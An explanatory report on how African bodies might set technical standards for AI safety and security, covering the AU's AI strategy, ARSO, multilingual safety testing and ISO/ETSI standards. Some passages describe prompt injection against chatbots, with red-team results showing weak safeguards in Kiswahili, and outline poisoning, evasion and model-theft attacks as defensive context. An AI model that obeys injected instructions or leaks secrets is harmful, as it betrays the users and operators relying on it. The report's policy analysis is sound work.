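# Technical standards for AI safety and security in Africa: how regional bodies set them

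## What technical standards are and who sets them in Africa

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Standards cover the dimensions of shipping containers, the purity of food and, in recent years, how organisations build and run artificial intelligence (AI). The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which the continent's ICT ministers endorsed in June 2024, includes standards for safe and secure AI among its action areas, as Serwano recounts in *The role of standards in Africa's AI strategy*.

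A regional or national body can set a standard by writing a new one or by adopting an existing one, with or without changes. Harmonisation means making the standards of several countries the same or equivalent, so that a firm can meet one standard and sell in all of those countries.

### Standards, regulations and principles

A technical regulation is a mandatory government rule on product or process characteristics. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* distinguishes it from a standard, which is voluntary. A law is broader than either and may create a regulator, set penalties and state an aim such as product safety, while leaving the detailed rules to technical regulations.

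Ethical principles are even less specific. In the United Nations University's *Standards for AI Governance Are Necessary for Africa's Flourishing Future*, rector Tshilidzi Marwala asks that AI systems respect Africa's cultural and linguistic diversity. No laboratory could test a chatbot against that sentence. To turn it into a standard, a committee would have to decide which languages to cover, which tasks the system must perform in them, how to count errors and how many to allow.

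Governments leave technical detail to standards because a law that specified everything would burden firms, require expertise that most ministries lack, and become outdated as technology changed, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025). The report describes an alternative in which the law requires products to be safe, caps sulphate at 50 milligrams per kilogram, and lets manufacturers prove compliance by using a named international standard or by other means. A committee can then revise the standard without waiting for parliament.

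Companies hold much of the technical knowledge needed to write standards, but a company that steers a standard its own way gains an advantage over its rivals. The World Bank cites reports that some large technology firms have joined several national standards bodies at once to shape emerging AI standards, and have hired local consultancies in countries where they have no office.

### From a packet of cloves to a certificate

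Suppose a firm in Zanzibar grinds and packs cloves for sale in Tanzania and Kenya. The standard for ground cloves limits moisture, dirt and contaminants, and describes how to sample and test them. A laboratory tests a packet and reports the figures. A certifier reads the report, perhaps inspects the mill, and issues a certificate that the cloves meet the standard. The laboratory and the certifier are both doing conformity assessment, which is testing, inspection or certification to show that a standard's requirements are met.

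The certificate is reliable only if the laboratory and certifier are competent. Accreditation is the formal recognition that they are. Checking the laboratory's scales is part of metrology, the science of measurement. Enforcement is the state's responsibility, so if Tanzania has made the contaminant limit compulsory, its inspectors can remove packets that exceed it from shops.

Kenyan officials never see the mill, but they can accept the Tanzanian certificate if both countries use the same standard and trust the same accreditation. Otherwise, the cloves may be tested again. The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO), which harmonises standards across the continent, chose "One Standard – One Test – One Certificate – Accepted Everywhere" as the theme of its November 2021 council meeting (MyJoyOnline, *ARSO, AfCFTA Secretariat sign MoU to drive ambitious free trade agreement*, 2021).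 This is still a goal. In its report on ARSO's general assembly, the IAF (2025), the world association of accreditation bodies, described continent-wide acceptance of accredited results as something the African bodies "aim to deliver".

### What changes when the object is an AI system

The chain works for cloves because they meet two conditions that an AI system does not. The packet sold in the shop is much the same as the packet tested in the laboratory, and a milligram is the same in Zanzibar and Nairobi.

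A developer can change a chatbot's underlying model, hidden instructions or filters overnight without changing the product's name, so a certificate issued in March may describe a system that is no longer available in June. A product standard therefore has to specify which changes require a new test. The alternative is to assess how the organisation tests and monitors its own updates, as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, does.

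Language is probably the harder problem for African standards bodies. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which government testers from Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and six other jurisdictions put translated prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages trailed English only slightly. In Kiswahili, though, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points in some categories of harm, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between them would learn rather little from their English scores. Both models were old by late 2026 and the testers scored one run per language, so the exercise is better evidence that language matters than of how current systems behave.

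*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, finds a much wider gap than the government trial. It reports that a model documented as 90% safe in English may have safeguards that fail 35 to 55% of the time in those languages. Different models, languages and prompts could account for much of the difference between the two results. If so, the choice of prompts would largely determine which models pass, which is a problem for anyone drafting a standard.

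Translating an English test does not solve this. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, points out that what counts as harmful varies between cultures and that the mechanisms behind a refusal in English do not automatically transfer. The law can also affect whether a test question works. The Canadian team in the joint exercise found that a prompt meant to test for copyright violation had become harmless, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

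A safety standard also has to define what counts as a pass. In *AfriGuard*, Azime (2026) tested models in ten African languages and English and found that they scored below 60% on appropriate safety behaviour, measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The models often avoided giving harmful help only because their answers were too garbled to be useful. A test that counted every unhelpful answer as safe would give a model credit for poor Amharic, and the same model might start giving dangerous answers once its Amharic improved.

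Measurement in AI testing is unsettled, and testers have no equivalent of the calibrated scales in the clove laboratory. To save labour, they often have a second AI model grade the answers. In the joint exercise, that model's grades differed from those of human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Kiswahili was not among the six, which is mildly encouraging for East Africa. But the annotators also changed their judgements when they saw a prompt again.

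### Safety and security

AI safety is protection from harm caused by an AI system. AI security is protection of the system from attack or misuse. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous medical advice in Hausa is a safety failure, even if everyone involved meant well. Unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7% of the 4,216 tests in GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, a collection that the mobile operators' association supported. (The share describes the collection and gives no failure rate, since the organisers kept only prompts that reliably made a model misbehave.)

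One security risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker types a message that makes, for example, a bank's chatbot ignore its instructions and reveal a password. Vij and colleagues used 251 prompts of this kind and found that safeguards against them were the weakest of the five categories they tested. In Kiswahili, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

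One weakness can cause both safety and security failures, and people often confuse the two terms. The joint exercise, for example, lists prompt injection as a "harm category" beside violent crime. The difference matters for a standard because the remedies differ. Protecting a medical system from intruders, for instance, does not prevent it from giving a wrong dose.

### The institutions

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, writes policy for the continent. The regional economic communities (RECs) sit below it. They are sub-regional blocs such as the East African Community, the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and the Southern African Development Community (SADC). The *Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area* (AfCFTA), a treaty that aims to create a single African market, treats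 the blocs' own free trade areas as its "building blocs".

ARSO is the AU's specialised agency for standards. African governments and the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa founded it in 1977, and its members are national standards bodies. In March 2024 it had 42 member countries and more than 80 technical committees, according to Engineering News' *African experts meet to discuss auto industry standardisation* (2024). The African Electrotechnical Standardization Commission (AFSEC), which dates from 2008, does similar work for electrical technology. The African Accreditation Cooperation (AFRAC) covers accreditation, and the Intra-Africa Metrology System (AFRIMETS) covers measurement. AU industry ministers recognised the four bodies in June 2013 as the continental platform for standards, accreditation and measurement, according to ARSO (2020).

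That recognition gave them no power over states or each other. The *Integrated Pan-African Quality Infrastructure Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Standardisation, Accreditation and Metrology* between ARSO, AFRAC, AFRIMETS and AFSEC creates no binding duty to cooperate and does not mention AI. AFSEC's main objective in the memorandum is better access to electricity, so ARSO looks like the more natural body to set AI standards, although AFSEC's international counterpart helps write them.

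The African Telecommunications Union (ATU) brings together governments and telecoms companies and prepares common African positions for international negotiations. It focuses more on networks and radio spectrum than on AI.

A national standards body, such as the Kenya Bureau of Standards, issues a country's standards and represents the country abroad. The Rwanda Standards Board, which dates from 2002, has published more than 4,130 standards, on subjects from food to chemicals.

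Three organisations dominate international standard-setting. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental network of 170 national standards bodies, with more than 25,000 standards and related documents, according to ISO (2025). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. ISO and IEC write AI standards through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), ITU has 194 member states and SC 42 has 48 participating members.

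The table shows how these bodies divide the work for ordinary goods. A body listed there may not yet do the same job for AI.

| Task | International and African bodies | Within each country |
|---|---|---|
| Write policy | AU, RECs | Government ministries |
| Write or adopt standards | ISO, IEC, ITU; ARSO, AFSEC, some RECs | National standards body |
| Test and certify | International testing and certification companies | Public and private laboratories and certifiers, often including the national standards body |
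| Check the testers | AFRAC, which recognises accreditation bodies | National accreditation body, or one that several countries share |
| Enforce | No continental product inspectorate | Regulators, customs officers and courts |

National governments are responsible for almost all enforcement. *Guidance for the setting-up of a National Technical Regulatory Framework* (Budoo, 2025), a guide for African governments, treats the national framework for technical regulation as a sovereign task that each state must carry out through its own law. AfCFTA members do have a duty to promote the adoption of international standards and of those from ARSO and AFSEC, as ARSO's *Africa Common Market* (2023) records. But that duty comes from an annex on technical barriers to trade that implements the protocol on trade in goods, according to a paper on technical regulation from PTB, Germany's metrology institute.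 The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also excludes services. A chatbot that runs in a foreign data centre looks more like a service than a good, so it is doubtful how far either set of rules applies to it.

Many national standards bodies appear in several rows of the table. The World Bank reports that they carry out conformity assessment in 94% of low-income countries and 82% of lower-middle-income ones. In developing countries, 75% of them also help set technical regulations, compared with 35% in high-income countries. ISO's guidelines call for separating the writing of standards from the checking of compliance, but a small standards body may need the testing fees to stay open. The conflict of interest is most serious when one organisation certifies products and also decides which rival certifiers are competent.

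## What the African Union's AI strategy asks for

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sets out what the AU hopes to do about AI between 2025 and 2030. The AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, wrote it with technical support from UNESCO. Most of its about sixty pages cover how to get more AI into African farms, clinics, schools and ministries, and how to find the data, electricity and skills needed. About two pages cover safety and security.

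The eleventh of fifteen action areas in the strategy's executive summary "provides for the adoption and implementation of technical standards" to make AI systems safe and secure across the continent. The rest of the strategy does not specify which standards to adopt or who should adopt them.

### How the standards drop out

After the summary, the strategy restates the fifteen action areas as objectives for 2030, then gives recommendations and actions for each theme. Most of the objectives closely match the action areas, but the eleventh drops the word "standards" and calls on Africans to "adopt and implement safety and security" when they design, develop and use AI systems. A standards body can adopt a standard by putting its own number and date on a document, but it is hard to say what adopting safety would involve.

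The strategy's section on safety and security lists five actions, and none of them is about writing, choosing or adopting a standard. One recommendation mentions "the highest standard of AI safety and security", but "standard" there just means "level". Standards are also missing from the strategy's "call for action" to the AU Commission, governments, companies and donors.

This may be a drafting error, or the drafters may have moved standards from safety to governance, since the first objective and several of the governance actions mention standards alongside regulations and codes of conduct. The table lists the main passages.

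| Part of the strategy | What it contains on standards | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, eleventh action area | Adopt and implement technical standards for safety and security | Not stated |
| First objective | Implement standards, regulations and codes of conduct by 2030 | Not stated |
| Eleventh objective | Safety and security, with no mention of standards | Not stated |
| Governance actions | "Practical tools and standards" for developing and deploying AI | Not stated |
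| Governance actions | "Regulatory standards" for the public procurement of AI | Not stated |
| Governance actions | Independent institutions that enforce standards "as they emerge" | Member states, with support |
| Data recommendations | Protocols with standards for sharing data securely | Not stated |
| Safety and security actions | Nothing | – |

Even on the more generous reading, the strategy would give a standards committee little to work from. "Practical tools and standards" could mean a certifiable specification or a two-page checklist. The strategy doesn't specify whether a standard should cover products or organisations, or whether to adopt an international text or write an African one.

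The strategy does not mention ISO, the IEC or ARSO, the body that harmonises standards across Africa. It does name the European Union's AI Act and Canadian and British rules as practice to consider. The list of contributors includes people from the African Telecommunications Union, the African Development Bank, the police cooperation body AFRIPOL and five regional economic communities, but nobody from ARSO.

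Institutional divisions probably explain why the strategy does not assign ARSO work on AI. The Commission's infrastructure and energy department produced the strategy, which went to the ministers responsible for communication and ICT, while industry ministers recognised ARSO as part of the continental quality system. There was some overlap, since one contributor to the strategy came from the Commission's trade and industry department. ARSO can still work on AI under its own mandate.

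### What "safe and secure" covers

The African Union's AI strategy uses one sentence to define safe and secure AI systems: unauthorised or malicious people cannot get into them, and no data breaches occur, or if one does, it is promptly noticed, resolved and isolated. This definition covers AI security but leaves out AI safety. A hospital chatbot that recommended a fatal dose in Hausa would still meet the definition if nobody had breached the system.

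The drafters then list threats that go well beyond break-ins:

- in the digital sphere, cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation, child sexual abuse images, gender-based violence and illegal surveillance;
- in politics and society, synthetic media that erode democratic engagement and trust in government;
- in the physical world, the dangers of building generative AI into critical infrastructure and military systems.

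A footnote credits the list to a British government paper on the risks of generative AI up to 2025, the year the AU's timetable began.

Most of these threats involve people using AI to hurt other people. This differs from the problem in the definition, because somebody who makes a deepfake of a presidential candidate is usually an authorised user of a properly working system. A standard for passwords, access rights and breach response would satisfy the definition but would not prevent the deepfake. Neither the definition nor most of the list covers a system that gets something wrong. One exception, in the discussion of warfare, is an AI system that incorrectly predicts a conflict. Each side then goes on higher alert in response to the other, and the false prediction helps to cause a real conflict.

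Ordinary malfunctions do appear elsewhere in the strategy. The chapter on risks includes bias. The governance section suggests that countries may lack rules for approving AI as a medical device, and the fatal dose would fall under such rules. Under inclusion and diversity, the strategy lists actions to build AI that works in African languages, but none to check that AI is safe in them. The trials in Kiswahili, Hausa and Amharic suggest that safety in these languages is one of the first things an African safety standard would need to address.

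By the end of the section, the meaning of "security" has also shifted to peace and security, in the sense of wars, coups and terrorism. Two of the section's five actions are about this. The shift had consequences, since the AU's most visible follow-up has been on peace and security.

### The actions on the list

For safety and security, the strategy provides for an expert group on AI's impact on peace and security, and for efforts to make governments more aware of that impact. It also provides for a centre of excellence, a review of national cybersecurity, and an annual conference.

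Under the strategy, the centre of excellence would analyse risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure, which is closer to the work of a think tank than of a laboratory that tests AI systems. The Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security in Africa would let governments, companies and international organisations exchange experience and discuss solutions. It could start a discussion about standards, but the strategy provides no text for participants to agree on.

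The actions in the governance section are more practical, and procurement standards are probably the most usable of them. A ministry that buys an AI system can write a standard into the contract, which makes it binding on the supplier without any new law. The strategy's stated purpose for procurement standards is "fair, just and inclusive" AI, but a health ministry could also require safety tests in the languages its patients speak. These requirements would apply only to systems that governments buy, not to chatbots that people download for themselves.

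The independent institutions would oversee the use of AI, enforce compliance with standards "as they emerge" and give redress to people whose rights an AI system violates. Governments would therefore set up the enforcers while the standards are still being developed. This has some merit, because a new regulator needs years to hire and train staff. But a regulator cannot punish a breach of a standard until a legislature makes that standard compulsory, and the strategy does not explain who would take that step.

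Two other proposals come close to conformity assessment, although the strategy does not use the term. One calls for "pre-emptive validation mechanisms" to check AI systems before schools use them. The other would have a regional AI Ethics Board review applications from research groups that want to build new, large-scale systems with significant effects on African societies. Both would need written criteria, so either could create demand for standards. The strategy does not specify whether a laboratory in California would have to apply to the Ethics Board, or what would happen if the board refused. This omission is important because most of the largest models come from outside Africa.

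The African Union's AI strategy comes closest to the trade argument for standards when it recommends harmonising rules on market access, taxation and intellectual property, so that an AI start-up can sell across the continent. Common technical standards would serve the same purpose, and "market access" might be meant to include them.

### What the endorsement commits states to

The strategy's acknowledgements page states that the AU's Executive Council, a body of government ministers, "adopted" it in Accra on 18–19 July 2024. In the record of that session, the African Union's *Decisions* (2024), the Council uses the weaker word "endorses" for the strategy, although it "adopts" a report from finance ministers elsewhere in the same decision. It is unclear whether the difference in wording has legal effect.

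The Council "requests" member states to support the implementation of the strategy and to promote it in global negotiations on AI governance. Its decision sets no deadline, does not require states to report on progress, and does not mention standards. A country that ignored the request would break no rule in the decision, whereas a treaty such as the AU's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data binds the states that ratify it. The strategy gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it into national policy.

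The decision also opens with a disclaimer that it "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union". This looks like standard caution, since it covers the reports of several ministerial committees, including one on youth and sport, but it still has a practical effect. In the preceding paragraph, the Council recalls a moratorium on creating new AU bodies and offices, then tells ministerial committees not to adopt structures or budgets without due process. The strategy proposes an advisory board, an ethics board, an expert group and several centres of excellence. Endorsing the strategy did not create any of them, and each new AU body would presumably need its own approval.

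The decision provides no money either. The Council calls on development banks, donors and the private sector to find the resources. At the same session it approved the AU's 2025 budget under what it called "severe austerity measures". International partners were due to supply 77.5% of the $388 million for programmes. If the AU begins work on AI standards, a foreign donor may well pay for it and may have a preference about whose standards the AU adopts.

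The endorsement does provide political cover. An official at a national standards body who wants a budget for an AI committee can now cite a text that the continent's ministers approved. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) suggests judging the strategy in roughly these terms, and reads it together with the Malabo Convention, the AU's data policy framework and a declaration on freedom of expression. The paper treats the strategy as an example of how African states can state shared priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages. By that measure, a vague line on standards is less of a failure because negotiators can add detail later, but it is of little help to a company that wants to know what to test.

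### The timetable and what the AU had delivered by December 2026

The strategy divides its work into two phases, with a review between them in 2027. In 2025 and 2026 the AU and its members were to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money and build up staff. They were also to create the AI advisory board and the centres of excellence. From 2028 the AU would carry out the "core projects" on the basis of the review.

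The strategy sets no separate deadline for technical standards. If they count as a governance framework, they belong to the phase that ends on 31 December 2026, but if they count as a core project, they are not yet overdue. The general target of 2030 applies either way.

The AU Commission was also supposed to write a five-year implementation plan, which would normally assign responsibility for the standards and set a deadline. As of 5 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one, though there may be one that is hard to find. The *AI Roadmap for Africa*, from the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, also covers 2025 to 2030. It may feed into the Commission's plan, but the strategy assigns that plan to the Commission, not the agency.

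The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a policy database entry from May 2026, still describes the African AI readiness index and the 2027 review as planned. The index is meant to track member states' progress. The entry mostly paraphrases the strategy, so it is only weak evidence that work on the index has not begun.

#### The advisory group on peace and security

Of the things the strategy asks for, the expert group is the clearest case of delivery. It came through the AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, while the rest of the strategy went through a different channel. The African Union's *Communiqué* (2024) records that the council held an open session on AI on 13 June 2024, the same day that the ICT ministers finished their meeting on the strategy. The session led to a request for a high-level advisory group on AI.

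Amani Africa, a think tank that follows the council's work, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* that the AU department for political affairs, peace and security issued terms of reference for the group in February 2025. It insists that this group is the same as the strategy's expert group. That seems right, since the subject is the same and a second group would duplicate the first.

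The African Union's advisory group on AI has nine members from across Africa, according to Eastleigh Voice's *AU calls for stronger AI regulations to tackle terrorism and political instability*. Members serve renewable four-year terms, and the group reports every six months. Its official description, on the African Union's page *AU Advisory Group on AI*, covers peacebuilding, democratic processes, cybersecurity, early warning of conflict, misinformation and the ethics of military AI, but doesn't mention technical standards. The group could recommend a standard as part of its cybersecurity advice, but it would have to pass the recommendation to another body.

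The group's chairperson, Samson Itodo, was among those who briefed the Peace and Security Council at a ministerial meeting in April 2026 (African Union, 2026). The ministers adopted a communiqué on 16 April, which Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists under "design and testing standards". This label is poor evidence that the Council has taken up technical standards, because it is the tracker's own classification and the same entry gives the policy instrument as "authority governance".

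Interest in AI on this side of the AU has kept growing. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) warn that AI has developed faster than the guardrails for it, within and between countries. In November 2026, the AU and the European Union made AI governance one of four priorities at their annual security talks, alongside maritime security, terrorism and an item on women (allAfrica, 2026). The AI item concerned AI "in relation to peace and security", so certifying a medical chatbot or a credit-scoring system would not fit it well.

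#### The advisory board, the conferences and the champion

The strategy's Advisory Board on AI is a separate proposal from the advisory group. The board would help the AU and its members with research on governance, technical assistance and training for policymakers. It would be a more natural place than the group to discuss standards. There was no public sign of the board by 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the end of the phase in which the AU was supposed to create it. The same is true of the regional AI Ethics Board and the annual conference on AI safety and security.

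In May 2025 the African Union Commission, the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, brought together participants from more than 40 African countries in Addis Ababa. The AU's press release, *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), reports commitments on infrastructure, datasets, computing power, skills and research. It mentions "innovative regulations" but no technical standards. The Executive Council had asked the Commission for an African conference on AI in 2025. This meeting may have been that conference, but the press release calls it a policy dialogue and does not connect it with the request.

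The Commission has also supported training through its Information Society Division, which helped produce the strategy and was one of three conveners of a school on internet governance in Accra in October and November 2026. APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* (2026) describes five and a half days of discussion, largely about AI, among judges, regulators, members of parliament, engineers and journalists. Some of them may later sit on standards committees or have to enforce the standards, so the training could plausibly help with both, though slowly.

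The AU has also named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as its Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace*, from Ethiopia's state news agency ENA, reports the foreign minister's view that the choice shows strong political momentum. But in Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* (2026), Hermela Brook argues that a champion is no substitute for institutions that set standards and enforce compliance, and that the AU has a poor record of carrying out its own summit decisions. Brook proposes a continental framework with monitoring, reporting duties for member states and a way to settle disputes.

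Brook's diagnosis fits other evidence. The Bennett School (2025) at the University of Cambridge examined 99 AU documents that bear on AI. Apart from the strategy and a few directives, it found mostly broader digital policies and communiqués, with non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination. The proposed remedy is less convincing for technical standards, which are voluntary by design and which firms often follow because a customer asks for a certificate. The AU's more immediate problem is that it has not chosen a standard, and until it does, a dispute procedure would have nothing to apply to.

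### Two councils outside the AU

Two other bodies, Smart Africa and its Africa AI Council, have names that suggest authority over African AI. Smart Africa is an alliance of African governments and technology companies. It published an *AI for Africa Blueprint* before the AU had a strategy, and one of its staff contributed to that strategy. Many declarations also address AI in Africa. At a summit in April 2025, for instance, delegates signed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration* reports that the declaration supports national policies in line with the AU's strategy and proposes a continent-wide platform for sharing policy tools.

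The Africa AI Council can recommend that governments adopt a particular international standard, publish its own guidance, or help pay for African experts to attend drafting meetings, but it cannot issue an African standard. Smart Africa is not an organ of the AU, and the members of ARSO and ISO are national standards bodies, so Smart Africa cannot use the council's terms of reference to give it a vote in either organisation. Companies could choose to follow a document that the council called a standard, but a recognised body would have to adopt it before it became a technical standard in the sense used here. The council could still have considerable influence, because a minister who has agreed to something there can press the national standards body to act on it.

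The Africa Public Interest AI Council is less directly involved in setting standards. It appears to be the advisory body that *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) describes as new in October 2026. That body will examine how AI policies affect public participation, cultural representation and democratic processes, with Kenya's 2027 election approaching. An advisory council like this cannot adopt standards or make governments enforce them. It could object publicly if a draft safety test left out languages that many voters speak. Where a national standards committee admits civil society, council members could also apply to join and object there.

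## What the international AI standards require and how well they fit African conditions

The African Union's AI strategy does not name a standard to adopt, and its purpose may explain why. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, argue that the AU wrote it mainly to present a common African position while the United Nations negotiated its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. They cite Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, who told ministers that the strategy would help to advocate that position. A text written for negotiation can be less detailed than a standards committee needs. The most likely candidates for adoption are five documents from ISO, the IEC and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

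| Document | Published | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | February 2023 | Managing AI risk | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | AI management systems | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | May 2025 | Assessing an AI system's impact on people | Guidance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Baseline security for AI systems | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | October 2026 | Attacks on AI systems | Guidance |

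An auditor can check an organisation against requirements. Guidance is advice, which organisations follow as far as they find it useful.

### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. Its clauses, which appear in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023), apply to any organisation that provides or uses AI, from a sole trader to a ministry. They share their numbering and much of their wording with ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a bank that already has an audited security system can extend it to cover AI.

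The organisation first sets the scope of its management system. It identifies what it uses AI for and in what role, for example as developer, supplier or customer. It lists everyone with a stake in the system, decides which of their demands it will address, and writes down what the management system covers. Anybody reading a certificate should check this scope, because a company can leave parts of itself out. An insurer could hold a valid certificate that covers its claims chatbot but not the model that sets its premiums.

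Senior managers then issue an AI policy, provide money and staff, and assign responsibility for meeting the standard and for reporting on performance. The policy must commit the organization to meeting "applicable requirements", such as the law.

The organisation then assesses its risks. It sets its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks, identifies what could go wrong, and estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies. It judges the likelihood where it can and compares the results with its criteria. It must design the method so that repeated assessments give consistent and comparable results, so a risk's rating should not change from "low" to "high" only because the organisation had a bad quarter.

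A separate impact assessment covers the consequences of an AI system for individuals, groups and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. The two assessments overlap, but a risk assessment also includes the organisation's own losses. A model that wrongly refuses loans to reliable people may lose the lender very little money but do those people great harm, which the impact assessment should cover.

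The organisation then chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. An annex lists 38 controls in nine groups, according to Advisera's *What is ISO 42001?*. Davies's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* describes the groups as covering AI policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers.

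An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls. It compares its own selection with the list to check that it has missed nothing necessary, then writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Management approves the plan and accepts any remaining risk. According to a note in the standard, controls may not always have their intended effect, which is a good reason for the clauses that follow.

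Those clauses cover training, records, day-to-day operation and checking. The organisation carries out the assessments it has planned, monitors performance, audits itself and has managers review the results. Davies points out that the organisation may choose what to measure. When an audit finds a failure, the organisation corrects it, deals with the cause and keeps improving the system. It can also choose to pay an outside certifier to audit it. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the rules for certifiers.

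An organisation can do all of this without reaching any particular level of accuracy or safety.

### Guidance on risk and impact

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to have a method for assessing risk but largely lets them choose it. ISO/IEC 23894 helps with that choice, though certifiers cannot issue certificates against it. TrustThink's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 Information Technology* (2023) summarises it as applying ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, to AI from design and data collection through to decommissioning. Covering the whole life cycle is useful because buyers tend to concentrate on the purchase. A clinic might, for instance, test a diagnostic model carefully before buying it but forget to ask what happens to patients' scans when the contract ends.

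ISO/IEC 42005 does a similar job for impact assessment. According to BSI's page on the standard (2025), it includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an assessment template, and it helps organisations align impact assessments with their privacy and human rights assessments. The template is probably the most useful part for a small organisation that has never done an impact assessment. Listing benefits as well as harms makes sense where patients may not be screened without an AI tool.

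ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is 39 pages long and is listed at 181 Swiss francs. That price would hardly matter to a bank, but it might to a three-person start-up that needs several of these standards.

### Securing AI against poisoning, evasion and theft

In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds false examples to the data a model learns from. In an evasion attack, the attacker gives an unaltered model an input designed to produce a wrong answer. An attacker can also steal a model by copying its files, or by asking it enough questions to build an imitation from the answers.

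ISO/IEC 27090 covers all three. It came out on 14 October 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) from ISS, the Serbian standards body. It comes from SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information security, rather than from SC 42. The standard covers at least a dozen types of attack, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, and has about a page on each, describing how the attack works, what it could do to the organisation, and how to detect and limit it.

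According to the same commentary, the standard mostly omits accidents, design flaws and malicious insiders. It also leaves out the use of AI to attack others. ISO/IEC 27090 therefore covers AI security but very little of AI safety, much like the AU strategy's definition of "safe and secure".

SC 27 has also worked on a companion text on AI and privacy. According to ISO27001security, national bodies were due to vote on it before the end of February 2026.

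ETSI's standard goes further than guidance. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles for the stages of a system's life, from design to disposal. Each principle breaks down into provisions, and the word "shall" marks the compulsory ones. Several deal with the three attacks:

- Against poisoning, developers must record where they obtained public training data. The record should give at least the source and the time of collection, so that they can check later whether a known bad source reached their model.
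- Against evasion, developers and operators must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs.
- Against theft, they must control access to models and data. A developer that lets outsiders query its model must also limit attacks through that channel, for example by capping the rate of queries.

"Must" here applies to any organisation that claims to meet the standard. ETSI has also written a guide with worked cases, such as a hospital chatbot that gives health advice, and a document on how to check conformity. The texts are free, and Estonia's standards body sends readers to a free download instead of selling ETSI standards (EVS, 2025).

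In *A world first* (2026), ETSI encourages countries everywhere to adopt the standard and calls it the first global standard of its kind. Calling it global is a slight overstatement. The standard builds on British government documents that drew comments from every inhabited continent, but its formal approval went through the standards bodies of more than 30 European countries.

The list of roles in ETSI's text also arguably leaves out people who are directly affected by an AI system but don't use it. The text defines "end-users" as people who use an AI system, and "affected entities" as individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on them. A market trader who is refused a loan because of a bank's AI model arguably fits neither definition. This looks like a drafting error, but an African body that adopted the text unchanged would copy it.

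### A lender in Nairobi

Suppose that a lender in Nairobi buys a credit-scoring model from a foreign company. It makes small loans by phone to market traders, motorcycle-taxi riders and salaried staff, and it wants to meet ISO/IEC 42001. (The lender and its figures are invented.)

The lender first records that it is both the supplier's customer and the provider of a service that depends on the model. It lists its borrowers, investors and regulators, and limits the scope to phone loans. Its board adopts an AI policy and makes the head of credit responsible for the system.

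Then it lists the risks. Irregular income should be near the top, since a model trained on data from people with monthly salaries may treat a trader's uneven earnings as a warning sign. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning that AI credit scoring could entrench financial exclusion if it doesn't account for informal economic practices. The paper also includes an anecdotal account from South Africa, in which historical data that left out black women led to more loan applications being rejected. This account doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is reason enough to list the risk.

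| Risk | Controls the lender might choose | Records |
|---|---|---|
| The model undervalues irregular income | Test it on past Kenyan loans; have staff review refusals near the cut-off | Test results, review decisions |
| Old lending data carry a bias against women | Compare wrongful refusals for women and men | Impact assessment |
| The supplier changes the model | Require notice in the contract; repeat the tests after each update | Version history, new results |
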